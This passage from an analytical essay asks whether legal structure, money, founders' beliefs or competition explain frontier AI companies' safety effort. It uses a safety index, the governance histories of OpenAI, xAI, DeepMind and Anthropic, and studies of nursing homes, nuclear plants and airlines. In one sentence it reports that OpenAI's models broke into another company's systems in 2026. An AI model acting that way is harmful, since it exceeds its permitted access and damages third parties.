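The index also credits companies for some of the things that are supposed to explain their safety effort, including legal structure. Without the governance and accountability domain, which contains the legal structure indicator, the remaining letter grades, converted to numbers, average 2.46 for Anthropic, 2.12 for OpenAI and 2.00 for Google DeepMind. The two public benefit corporations average 2.29 and the other seven companies 0.76. The leaders stay in the same order, so credit for legal structure explains little of the gap.

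Belief also affects the scores. The experts saw evidence on whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and whether the company had endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be made safe. A company whose leaders talk about danger can therefore earn a higher score without doing any more safety work. Law affects the scores too, because companies get credit in the index for signing the European Union's code of practice.

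A more serious problem is that the founders' beliefs may have produced both the legal form and the effort. A small example is Mauhn, a Belgian start-up in the 2020 survey that limited its investors' profits and described itself as focused on ethics and safety. Its founder wrote that he was inspired by effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI. His beliefs would be enough to explain both the profit cap and the interest in safety. The founders of Anthropic and OpenAI also expressed concern about AI from the beginning, and the index includes no public benefit corporation with unconcerned founders for comparison.

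The institute's own opinions are another possible source of bias. Its president, Max Tegmark, complained in the press release for the previous edition that American AI companies "remain less regulated than restaurants" (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). In February 2026 the institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. It also promotes the statement on superintelligence that the index rewards companies for endorsing.

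These opinions would distort the comparison between legal forms only if they helped Anthropic and OpenAI more than the others, not if they made the experts harsher towards everyone. They could have helped Anthropic, because the experts also grade companies' attitudes to regulation and Anthropic endorsed California's law on frontier AI. But OpenAI opposed that law and still came second.

### Google DeepMind and the case against legal form

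Google DeepMind is the most useful company in the table because it belongs to an ordinary listed company but resembles the two leaders in other ways. It has plenty of money, it works at the frontier, and its chief executive talks publicly about AI's dangers. It scores 0.69 points more than Meta and only 0.27 less than OpenAI. If legal form were the deciding factor, its score should be close to Meta's.

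The 0.27 gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind is small for this kind of grading. They received the same grade in three of the six domains, and OpenAI was one step ahead in the other three, for example with a D+ against a D. If all seven experts had graded every domain, two of them could have closed the gap by grading Google DeepMind a full letter higher in each one. Some experts skipped some domains, so one expert might have been enough. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how far the experts disagreed.

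Google DeepMind does better still on published research, with 40 safety papers to OpenAI's 28, although Anthropic has more than either. Ranked by papers, the public benefit corporations come first and third. Two companies picked at random would rank at least that high 1 time in 18, instead of 1 in 36.

The totals hide a change over time, however.

| Year | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
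| 2023 | 7 | 2 | 13 |
| 2024 | 11 | 12 | 11 |
| 2025 | 20 | 9 | 9 |
| 2026, to the end of May | 8 | 5 | 7 |

Google DeepMind has published 12 more papers than OpenAI, but 11 of that difference comes from 2023. Since then, Google DeepMind has published 27 papers and OpenAI 26. Anthropic published more in 2025 than both of them together. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, so their shared legal form cannot explain why they differ much more than OpenAI and Google DeepMind do.

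The counts have their own weaknesses. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman compiled the list up to July 2025, and the institute extended it and added companies he had not covered. The list includes work on subjects such as interpretability, the oversight of more capable systems and tests for dangerous abilities, and leaves out research that mainly improves capability. Two people could disagree about which work belongs on it. A company with more researchers also tends to publish more, whatever its priorities.

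The whistleblowing scores come closer to measuring legal structure, because they cover what employees can do when managers ignore a danger. The institute's staff checked each policy against 29 criteria, such as whether employees can report anonymously and whether the company protects people who report broken safety promises. Anthropic scored 5.7, Google 5.6 and OpenAI 5.4, though Google supplied much of its evidence privately through the questionnaire, while the other two had published their policies. All of these scores cover written rules. The experts judged that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had protected critics less well than their written policies promised.

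Legal form may still affect who can stop a release. The gap between Anthropic and its two closest rivals is widest in the governance domain, where Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release over its executives' objections. But OpenAI is a public benefit corporation, and its rules still let its leaders overrule its safety advisers.

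### What the scores suggest about money

The index counts against the idea that projects work on safety once they have the money. SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026 valued the company at about $250 billion. A valuation is not a safety budget, but a company worth that much could surely pay for a few researchers. xAI has no papers on the list, and its overall score is 0.65. Z.ai, whose yearly expenses Epoch AI put at roughly $0.3 billion, scored 0.88.

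Money may still be necessary for a high score. The four leading companies are all extremely rich or have a rich parent company, and no small developer reached even 1.0. Some of the practices that the experts reward are expensive. Google DeepMind, for example, has a fund that gives outside safety researchers $5 million to $15 million a year, and OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to a similar fund. A developer with $10 million a year could not match either fund, however much its leaders cared about safety.

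Like total safety spending, the index favours rich companies, because it scores them on whether they run a programme, not on what share of their budget the programme takes.

The scores also fit poorly with the claim that investors reduce effort on safety. Anthropic and OpenAI have raised enormous sums and came first and second. But both might have done more on safety under less commercial pressure, and comparing companies cannot show what the same company would have done with different investors.

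### What the scores suggest about belief

Mistral fits well with the view that belief explains safety effort. It ranked last, and the Future of Life Institute found that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the dangers of frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them. The leaders of all three top-ranked companies have acknowledged that the danger could be catastrophic.

xAI fits badly, at least if we go by what Elon Musk has said about the threat to civilisation. The experts noticed a gap between his personal statements and the company's conduct. He supported an earlier Californian safety bill, for instance, while xAI itself stayed silent on most questions of policy. One can rescue the theory by pointing to his hope that a curious AI would be a safe one, but that explanation is easier to offer after seeing the score than before.

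The index's existential safety domain covers plans and research for controlling systems that match or surpass people. Of the index's domains, it is the closest to what the 2001 proposal meant by thorough design. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. So leaders who say they believe in the danger do more than those who don't, but in the experts' opinion none of them has a credible plan. The index therefore contains no example of belief leading to thorough design rather than just more precautions.

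### What the scores suggest about competition and law

For now, the law clearly leaves companies room to choose how much effort they put into safety. Anthropic and xAI are both American companies under the same laws, yet their scores differ by 2.01 points, which is most of the 2.33 points between the top and bottom of the table. The laws were new, and some had not yet taken effect when the institute stopped collecting evidence, so they may narrow the gap later.

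The three Chinese companies are closer together, between 0.47 and 0.88, but their low scores are hard to interpret. Chinese rules require companies to register algorithms, label AI-generated content and pass security assessments before launch, but no binding national rule deals with the most extreme risks of frontier AI. Companies in China also publish fewer voluntary promises, perhaps because they show their compliance to officials instead of the public. The Future of Life Institute explained the Chinese system to its experts so that they could allow for this.

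The current harms domain offers a partial check on the influence of disclosure, because its grades depend on outside tests of the models and reported accidents as well as on what companies publish. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both received a C- in this domain, above Meta's D-. If disclosure mattered less in the other domains, the gap between the American and Chinese companies might shrink.

Companies' scores are related more closely to their position in the race than to their country. The Future of Life Institute considered Anthropic's model the strongest at the time, and Anthropic came first. DeepSeek had fallen out of the ten most capable when the institute chose its companies, and came second to last. This agrees with the laboratory game in which players who were behind took more risks. Capability is also another confounder, because the two public benefit corporations are among the leaders.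 A company with a strong model can attract money and safety researchers, and it has more dangerous abilities to test for, so it might score well under any legal form.

### Whether the ranking holds

Other groups rank AI companies, but several of the rankings share evidence. SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates companies' published safety frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. The list of safety papers began as part of AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman's website for comparing companies. If these rankings agree with the index, that is partly because they describe the same documents.

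The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project, measures only how much developers disclose about their models. A careful but secretive company would score badly on it and might rank below a careless one that discloses more. The study of promises to the White House similarly gave companies no credit for precautions they kept private. None of these comparisons can replace a count of what companies spend on safety.

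Cumming reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also led the previous edition of the index, in December 2025, which covered eight companies. Most of the experts and 35 of the 37 indicators were the same in both editions, so the repeated result is better evidence that the method is consistent than that it is correct.

Lower in the ranking, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and Meta rose from sixth to fourth within about seven months. xAI's fall may partly reflect less disclosure, because it did not answer the questionnaire this time. It had also just changed owners.

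Meta's rise from a D to a D+ is more interesting because it remained an ordinary company throughout and had never been short of money. In that time it published a fuller safety framework, tested its models more and opened them to more outside testing. The experts noticed that its attitude to the risks of advanced AI had changed after a leadership reshuffle, as the belief view would predict. But American and European legal deadlines were approaching in the same months. Meta's new framework also dropped the old one's promise to stop work on a model that reached the most dangerous level.

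## What happened when organisations chose or changed their legal form

Meta's grade rose while it remained an ordinary company, so its legal form cannot explain the rise. The reverse test is whether safety effort changed at organisations that did change their legal form. These organisations usually keep most of their founders and staff, so comparing each one before and after the change avoids some of the differences that make it hard to compare Anthropic with, say, Mistral.

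A change of legal form often comes with other changes, such as a new investor who cares about safety, and these can confound any link between legal form and safety effort. Any pattern among frontier companies is also based on just four organisations: OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, which have changed their legal structures, and Google DeepMind, which tried to and failed.

### OpenAI's capped-profit company

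Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The directors chose their own successors, and no shareholder could replace them. The founders soon realised that donations would not pay for their plans, according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026).

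In 2019 OpenAI's board moved the business and all its employees into a new company so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion. The nonprofit's directors kept control. The new company capped investors' profits, at 100 times their investment according to Gadinis, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The cap was generous, since someone who invested $10 million could receive $1 billion before reaching it. OpenAI also warned investors that they might lose everything and should think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". It dropped the words about financial return from its mission statement.

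OpenAI's safety effort did not obviously fall when its legal form changed. In February 2019, a month before announcing the new company, it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and it did not release that version until November. In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues found that OpenAI was doing dedicated safety work. The large changes in its safety effort came later, while its legal form stayed the same.

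| Date | What OpenAI did | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 2023 | Tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it | Capped-profit company under a nonprofit |
| July 2023 | Promised 20 percent of its computing power to the Superalignment team | The same |
| May 2024 | Disbanded the team | The same |
| By April 2025 | Gave some testers only days with new models, according to the Financial Times | The same |

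OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its process more efficient, so shorter tests may not be proportionally worse. Even so, legal form cannot explain why the company made a large promise in 2023 and disbanded the team ten months later. Meanwhile, ChatGPT had become a huge business, and OpenAI's competitors were releasing strong models. People who think legal form matters can reply that the nonprofit's board lost its real power in November 2023, although its legal powers stayed the same.

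### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The board that dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023 had six members, including Altman and Brockman. The other four, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and three people from outside the company, announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Fried and Reiter think the directors were at least partly worried that he was selling products too quickly and telling the board too little. For example, the board learned of ChatGPT's release only afterwards. Personal conflicts may also have played a part, so the dispute may not have been purely about safety.

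Microsoft, which owned 49 percent of the company, learned of the decision moments before the public did. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One director answered that destroying it "could be consistent with the board's mission". A director of an ordinary company would struggle to defend that position, so the nonprofit form probably affected what the board was willing to do.

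OpenAI's legal form did not give the board enough power to make Altman's dismissal last. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues, and by November 20 about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever, who had helped to dismiss Altman, also signed it. Altman returned as chief executive, and all but one of the original directors left the board.

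Fried and Reiter argue that directors with a social mission can defeat their own purpose by doing too much, although critics usually complain that such directors will give in to investors. Fried told Gioino (2026), in an interview for *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that the board had probably made OpenAI less safe, because Altman was still in charge while the directors and leading researchers who worried most about safety had gone.

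Their other example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The arrangement lasted about two decades without a public fight. In 2021 the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli partner's licence. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever gave the partner a permanent right to sell the ice cream there. Unilever later spun off the business, and the new owner adopted a term limit that removed three of the directors, who are challenging it in court.

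These two cases are only weak evidence that OpenAI's board made the company less safe, because we don't know what OpenAI would have done if the directors had not fired Altman. Some of the researchers might have left anyway, and one of Kahn's sources said the Superalignment team was short of chips from the start.

### OpenAI becomes a public benefit corporation

When OpenAI planned to restructure again, its first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Former employees and charities petitioned the attorneys general of Delaware and California to stop it. In May 2025 OpenAI changed the plan to keep the nonprofit in control. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman said it would "maybe be easier" to raise money as a normal company, but that OpenAI's mission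 was a reason not to become one.

OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the corporation's directors, and the foundation's safety committee can veto decisions that affect safety. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI called the result the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry.

In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, which had opposed the plan, lists 20 concessions that the two attorneys general won from OpenAI. The most important is that directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests when they make decisions about safety and security. Delaware law would otherwise have required them only to balance the two. The group still considered the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose, but much better than the original plan.

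This concession is probably the clearest effect of legal form in OpenAI's history. The attorneys general could demand it because the founders had chosen a nonprofit ten years earlier. If OpenAI had begun as an ordinary company, its shareholders could have reorganised it, and neither state would have had a charity to protect. Private enforcement has been less successful. Musk sued his former colleagues for allegedly breaking a founding agreement, and a federal jury ruled against him in May 2026.

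Fried doubts that the new directors are any more constrained than those of 2023. He told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board, and nearly every director of the foundation also sits on the company's board. A safety committee can veto the company's decisions, but its members may therefore be reluctant to veto something they or their colleagues have already approved. Fried also expects OpenAI to ask the attorneys general for easier terms if its structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public. He thinks the removal of "safely" from the mission statement, which also worried critics, matters little because the foundation must still attend to safety.

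Several other things changed at the same time. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI became 27 percent (Virginia Business, *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, 2025). OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's computing services, and Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI with computing (Fortune, 2025). The foundation also promised $25 billion for health and AI safety. This could add little to safety work if most of it goes to health, and grants to outsiders would not count as OpenAI's own safety effort.

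The evidence since then is mixed. OpenAI's overall grade from the Future of Life Institute fell from C+ to C between December 2025 and July 2026, but it kept publishing safety papers at about the same rate. In the summer of 2026 it delayed training to strengthen its defences, but only after its models had broken into another company's systems. A one-step drop in grade and one response to an emergency are too little evidence to show that the new legal form raised or lowered its safety effort.

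### xAI's year as a benefit corporation

Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a legal form similar to Delaware's public benefit corporation. Nevada law required the company to have an outsider assess its effect on society each year and to publish a report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. State records cited in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* show that xAI gave up the status in May 2024. As far as is known, it has never explained why. It raised about $6 billion in the same month, but it is unclear whether the two events are connected.

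Few people noticed that xAI had stopped being a public benefit corporation. A year later, Musk's own lawyer still described it as one in court papers, according to a Dailymotion summary of CNBC's reporting, and Fortune made the same mistake in an article on OpenAI. The campaign group that found the records accused xAI of using the status for publicity. xAI never published a report on its public benefit, but it held the status so briefly that at most one or two reports could have been due.

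If benefit status had been protecting xAI's safety effort, that effort should have fallen after the company gave up the status in May 2024. The little evidence available weakly suggests that it rose. The same month, xAI and 15 other companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and xAI released a draft in February 2025. But a framework is a minimal precaution at best. The Future of Life Institute found no sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI in 2026, and there is no evidence that the company had one in 2023. The case therefore shows that a company can hold benefit status without doing much for safety, but not what would happen if a careful company gave it up.

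xAI's grade fell from D to F between the institute's December and July editions. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, between the two editions, so the change of owner may have contributed to the fall. xAI's failure to answer the latest questionnaire may also have lowered its grade.

### Google DeepMind's bid for independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014. DeepMind's founders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure because they thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Parmy Olson described the negotiations in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021. As early as 2017, DeepMind's leaders had told staff about a plan to separate from Google. They later proposed a company limited by guarantee, a British form without shareholders that charities often use. Google's parent company, Alphabet, would have continued to fund DeepMind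 and received an exclusive licence to its technology, but could never have used that technology for weapons or surveillance.

Google ended the talks about DeepMind's independence in the spring of 2021. Olson reported that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work instead. DeepMind's founders had already sold the company, so they could only ask for independence. Alphabet was also paying for research that lost hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

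DeepMind's leaders had the belief in the mission that usually leads to an unusual legal form, but they did not get one. DeepMind's later safety record, which is close to OpenAI's, suggests that such leaders can sustain a considerable safety effort inside an ordinary company, at least while the parent is rich and willing to pay. An independent DeepMind might still have done more. Google also merged DeepMind with another of its AI laboratories in 2023, which gave it more staff and more responsibility for products.

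In February 2025 Google dropped its public promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. The limits proposed for DeepMind might have prevented this for DeepMind's technology if they had been a binding condition of its licence. However, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also retreated from earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI and Anthropic had a trust, but neither arrangement kept the original ban in place.

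### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei has explained that they believed AI models would keep improving as developers used more computing power, and that making them safe would take additional work. They left an organisation controlled by a nonprofit and set up a for-profit public benefit corporation. They evidently did not think nonprofit control was enough to give them what they wanted, or necessary for safety work.

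In 2023 Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors with the right incentives to balance profit against the public interest at "key junctures", when its decisions could affect people far beyond the company. The trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial interest in Anthropic. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust was to have the power to elect one of the company's five directors at first, then two, and eventually three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. The company must also warn the trustees before it takes certain major actions.

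By October 2026 the trust could fill four of the board's seven seats. The forum writer loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of those four had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trust's fourth director had joined only in April, so its appointees had been a majority of the sitting board for a few weeks at most. The trust could have restored that majority by filling the empty seat, as loops urged.

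A large enough majority of investors could also end the trust and remove the directors it had chosen, although Anthropic had not published the full terms. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post, criticised the company for never showing that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Fried considers the trust's weakness an advantage, because trustees who can lose their positions will avoid extreme decisions. But trustees who back down whenever investors are angry enough would also back down over an expensive safety measure, when the trust's protection would matter most.

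There has been no known open conflict between the trust and the company. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. The trust was in place and did not prevent the change, but the trustees may have agreed with it. Anthropic has refused at least one compromise at a financial loss, when it rejected the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models and lost the contract. The founders' beliefs would be enough to explain that refusal, and no public evidence links the trust to it.

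### The founders' controlling share

When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, its founders obtained a second layer of protection. The company's leaders would hold extra votes for the first time, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The company justified this by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", in a draft of the filing that Reuters saw and Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026) reprinted.

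The October 2026 filing describes five classes of shares, which Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Holder | Power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9 percent in total |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | A single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters |
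| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | A single share that elects most of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few matters |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | No votes, except where the law requires them |

The founders and the trust together elect every director through their shares, so public investors cannot replace a board they think spends too much on safety. The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Its trustees can choose directors who would resist a dangerous release, but they cannot stop such a release themselves.

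The trust's independence from the founders is less certain. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. OpenAI's employees kept Altman in his job in 2023, and Anthropic's employees have now gained a formal role in its governance. Many of Anthropic's employees presumably joined because they care about safety, but they also own shares whose value could fall if the company delayed a model.

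The founders' finances may make them more willing to accept delays for safety. Each of the seven holds about 240 million Class A shares. Together they own roughly 10 percent of Anthropic, judging by the 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the company, that it has put into a public benefit fund. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their holdings, which would leave them with about 2 percent of the company and the same 50.1 percent of the votes. A safety delay that reduced Anthropic's value by $10 billion would then cost them about $200 million in total, compared with $1 billion before the gifts. But they would still be very rich, and a desire to win the race could influence them as much as money.

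This structure protects the founders' judgement more than it protects safety. If they came to care less about safety, shareholders who wanted more caution could not outvote them. The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained at Anthropic for 90 days, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company after that. He thinks the trustees look like a good governance body but not like AI safety experts. The current four are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist.

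Anthropic went public in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Later that month, Amodei announced the six-week delay in training the next model. Mowshowitz had concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did, so the delay was better than he expected. The new shareholders had no power to stop it, which fits the idea that legal form can protect safety effort. But the same founders had held back the first version of Claude in 2022, before the trust or the controlling share existed.

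### The same belief under different legal forms

The founders of these organisations generally worried about AI before they chose a legal form, so their beliefs may well have led them to look for one that would protect their plans. Their fears about who would control powerful AI led them to different forms. OpenAI's founders chose a nonprofit, Anthropic's chose a public benefit corporation with a trust, and DeepMind's asked for a company without shareholders.

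After Sutskever left OpenAI, he and two partners founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. They said it would have "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligent AI, and promised to protect the work from short-term commercial pressure by selling nothing until they had built it. But Gioino reports that Sutskever did not create a body that could overrule investors, and neither did Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, at her own new company. Sutskever may have decided against one because he had seen such a body fail from the inside.

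Safe Superintelligence therefore depends on its founders and on investors who accept their plan. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion. Meta reportedly tried to buy it that year and then hired one of its three founders. Sutskever's refusal to sell kept the company independent, which is what a protective legal structure is supposed to do. Outsiders cannot tell how much the company spends on safety, because it describes everything it does as safety work. It also plans to release nothing until its final product is ready, so there are fewer decisions on which investors could press it. The hardest of these will come if its money runs out before it has a product.

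Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero as a nonprofit in Montreal in June 2025, with about $30 million from donors. He said this form would shield its research from commercial and government pressure. LawZero is trying to build what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals of its own. The system could check actions proposed by companies' AI agents and block any it predicts would be too dangerous. This is thorough design in the sense of the 2001 proposal, because safety determines what kind of system the researchers build.

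Bengio could choose a nonprofit partly because he wanted to do something cheaper than train the largest models. His $30 million is about 0.3 percent of what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spends in a year. OpenAI also began as a nonprofit with a similar concern for humanity, but within four years it gave investors a share of its profits because it needed more money than donors would provide. If Scientist AI needs frontier-scale computing power, LawZero will face the same choice. It could ask governments for money, but they might want some control over the research in return.

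## What other hazardous industries show about ownership, money and safety

Four organisations that changed their legal form, or tried to, are too few to show how legal form affects safety. Researchers who study nursing homes, power plants, airlines and factories can compare hundreds or thousands of organisations. They can also count deaths, fires and injuries instead of relying on published safety frameworks. Their results give a rough idea of how much ownership, money and managers' attitudes matter, although the studies mostly measure harm rather than the effort to prevent it.

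### Nonprofit and for-profit nursing homes

Nursing homes fit Hansmann's theory of nonprofits well, because families cannot easily judge the care and many residents are too frail to complain or leave. In 2009 Comondore and colleagues combined 82 studies comparing nonprofit and for-profit homes. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* (Ronald, McGregor and colleagues, 2016) reports four main results. The last column of the table below gives the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well.

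| Measure | Nonprofit homes compared with for-profit homes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Amount or quality of staffing | 11% higher | 7% to 14% higher |
| Pressure ulcers (bedsores) | 9% lower | 2% to 17% lower |
| Use of physical restraints | 7% lower | 18% lower to 5% higher |
| Failings found by inspectors | 10% lower | 22% lower to 4% higher |

Chance probably doesn't explain the gaps in staffing and pressure ulcers, but it could explain the other two. Every statistically significant result favoured nonprofit homes in 40 of the 82 studies, and for-profit homes in only three. The pattern is consistent but the differences are small, so many for-profit homes probably provide better care than many nonprofits.

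Later work in Germany found a similar pattern. *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany's Nursing Homes* (Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues, 2015) used official audits of all 10,168 homes in the country, 41 percent of them for-profit. The for-profit homes did worse in five of six categories of quality, but they also charged about 10 percent less. Lower prices may therefore explain part of the gap in quality.

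The main weakness of these comparisons is that nobody assigns residents to homes at random, so for-profit homes might take sicker people. Two US studies that Ronald and colleagues describe, covering almost 14,000 homes, used distance to address this. People tend to choose a home nearby, and whether the nearest one is a nonprofit has little to do with their health. Both studies found that for-profit homes sent more residents to hospital, and one also found more pain and poorer mobility among their residents.

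In the United States and Sweden, nursing homes that became for-profit later got worse on some measures. Homes that became nonprofit improved, but they began improving before the change, so the new legal form cannot have caused all of the improvement. Perhaps people who wanted better care also wanted to run a nonprofit. Similarly, founders who fear AI may both choose an unusual legal form and spend more on safety.

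The effect of legal form also seems to depend on the competition. For-profit homes tend to be better too in regions where public and nonprofit homes dominate. Where for-profit homes dominate, some nonprofits behave much like businesses and pursue revenue at the expense of quality. Companies dominate frontier AI, so a nonprofit developer might face the same pressure.

### When private equity firms take over

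When a private equity firm buys a for-profit nursing home, the home stays for-profit, so its legal form cannot explain any change in its care. Private equity firms buy companies, often with a lot of borrowed money, and usually aim to sell them at a profit within a few years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) covers 4.2 million short-stay patients and about 12,400 for-profit US homes between 2000 and 2017, including 1,674 that private equity firms bought.

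A simple comparison showed only about 2 percent more deaths after private equity firms bought nursing homes, but the new owners also admitted healthier patients, which hid part of the effect. Gupta and colleagues used distance to correct for this and found that going to a home owned by private equity raised a patient's chance of dying during the stay or the next 90 days by 11 percent. If 15 patients in 100 would otherwise have died, one or two more would die. Nursing assistants spent 3 percent less time per patient, and the homes' interest payments more than tripled.

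Private equity firms preferred larger nursing homes in cities with more profitable patients, so the result may not apply to the homes they passed over. Some patients did as well or slightly better under the new owners. An earlier study of five chains in Ohio found little sign of worse care, though it did not cover deaths.

In other industries, private equity seems to have made workplaces safer. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found a large and lasting fall in injury rates after private equity firms bought publicly listed companies. The fall was 11 to 15 percent, according to the University of Georgia's *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces*. In a 2018 version of the study, injuries fell only at companies that had been listed before the buyout, and the researchers linked this to the companies no longer facing pressure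 from investors for short-term results. Anthropic's public investors could put similar pressure on it, but they cannot replace its board, because the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust together elect all the directors.

The results are probably opposite because the harm falls on different people. When a worker is injured, the owner loses production and may find it harder to hire. A nursing home loses much less when a patient dies, because the average home gets 75 percent of its revenue from the government and patients tend to pick the nearest home whatever its quality. Gupta and colleagues found that quality fell mainly at homes that relied most on Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans.

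### Nuclear plants with a stronger profit motive

From the late 1990s, several US states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities transferred about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety improved after the transfers, although critics had feared that the new owners would neglect it to make a quick profit.

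The version of the study in Hausman's 2013 dissertation covers 103 reactors and compares changes at the transferred reactors with changes at the rest over the same years. Relative to the rest, the transferred reactors' unplanned shutdowns and power changes fell by 17 percent, fires by 46 percent and serious enforcement actions by 35 percent. These estimates are all too imprecise to rule out no change. But the transferred reactors were also producing more electricity, and for a given output their unplanned shutdowns and power changes fell by 28 percent, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

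The old owners were mostly investor-owned companies too, so these transfers strengthened a profit motive that already existed. Regulators had set the old utilities' prices to cover their costs, and the utilities could often pass the cost of a shutdown on to customers. The new owners lost the revenue themselves. Reactors are expensive to build but cheap to run, so an owner loses a lot of potential profit every day a reactor is idle. Much of the maintenance that prevents shutdowns also makes a reactor safer.

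The improvement may be smaller than Hausman thought. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of unplanned shutdowns after correcting what they considered problems in its data and methods. The effect became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Still, the case suggests that a stronger profit motive does not necessarily make a dangerous plant less safe.

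Nobody can directly observe the chance of a meltdown, however, so Hausman used minor events as a guide. She acknowledged that the new owners might neglect dangers that don't interrupt production, such as poor storage of spent fuel or weak site security, unless inspectors noticed and could shut the plant. An AI company might similarly fix faults that crash its product but neglect to protect its models from theft.

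### Profits and accidents at airlines

The evidence that money makes safety possible is strongest for small airlines. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the accidents of 35 US airlines in each year between 1957 and 1986 with their profits in the year before. A typical increase in operating margin, 7.6 percentage points, was associated with a 7.4 percent lower accident rate. For an average airline in the 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

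Good managers might produce both high profits and safe flights, which would make money look more important to safety than it is. So Rose also compared each airline with itself in other years. The link between profit and safety became stronger, so lasting differences in management cannot explain it. But airlines averaged only about 1.3 accidents a year, which made it hard to tell which airlines accounted for the result.

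Profits were more clearly linked to reports of less serious incidents. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of profit margin went with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents. At large ones, higher profits went with more reports, and profits had no clear link to accidents. Airlines file these reports themselves, so the difference may partly reflect how honestly they report. Frontier AI companies resemble the large airlines more than the small ones, and xAI's low score despite its wealth fits that comparison. Extra money might improve safety more at a small developer that cannot afford outside tests.

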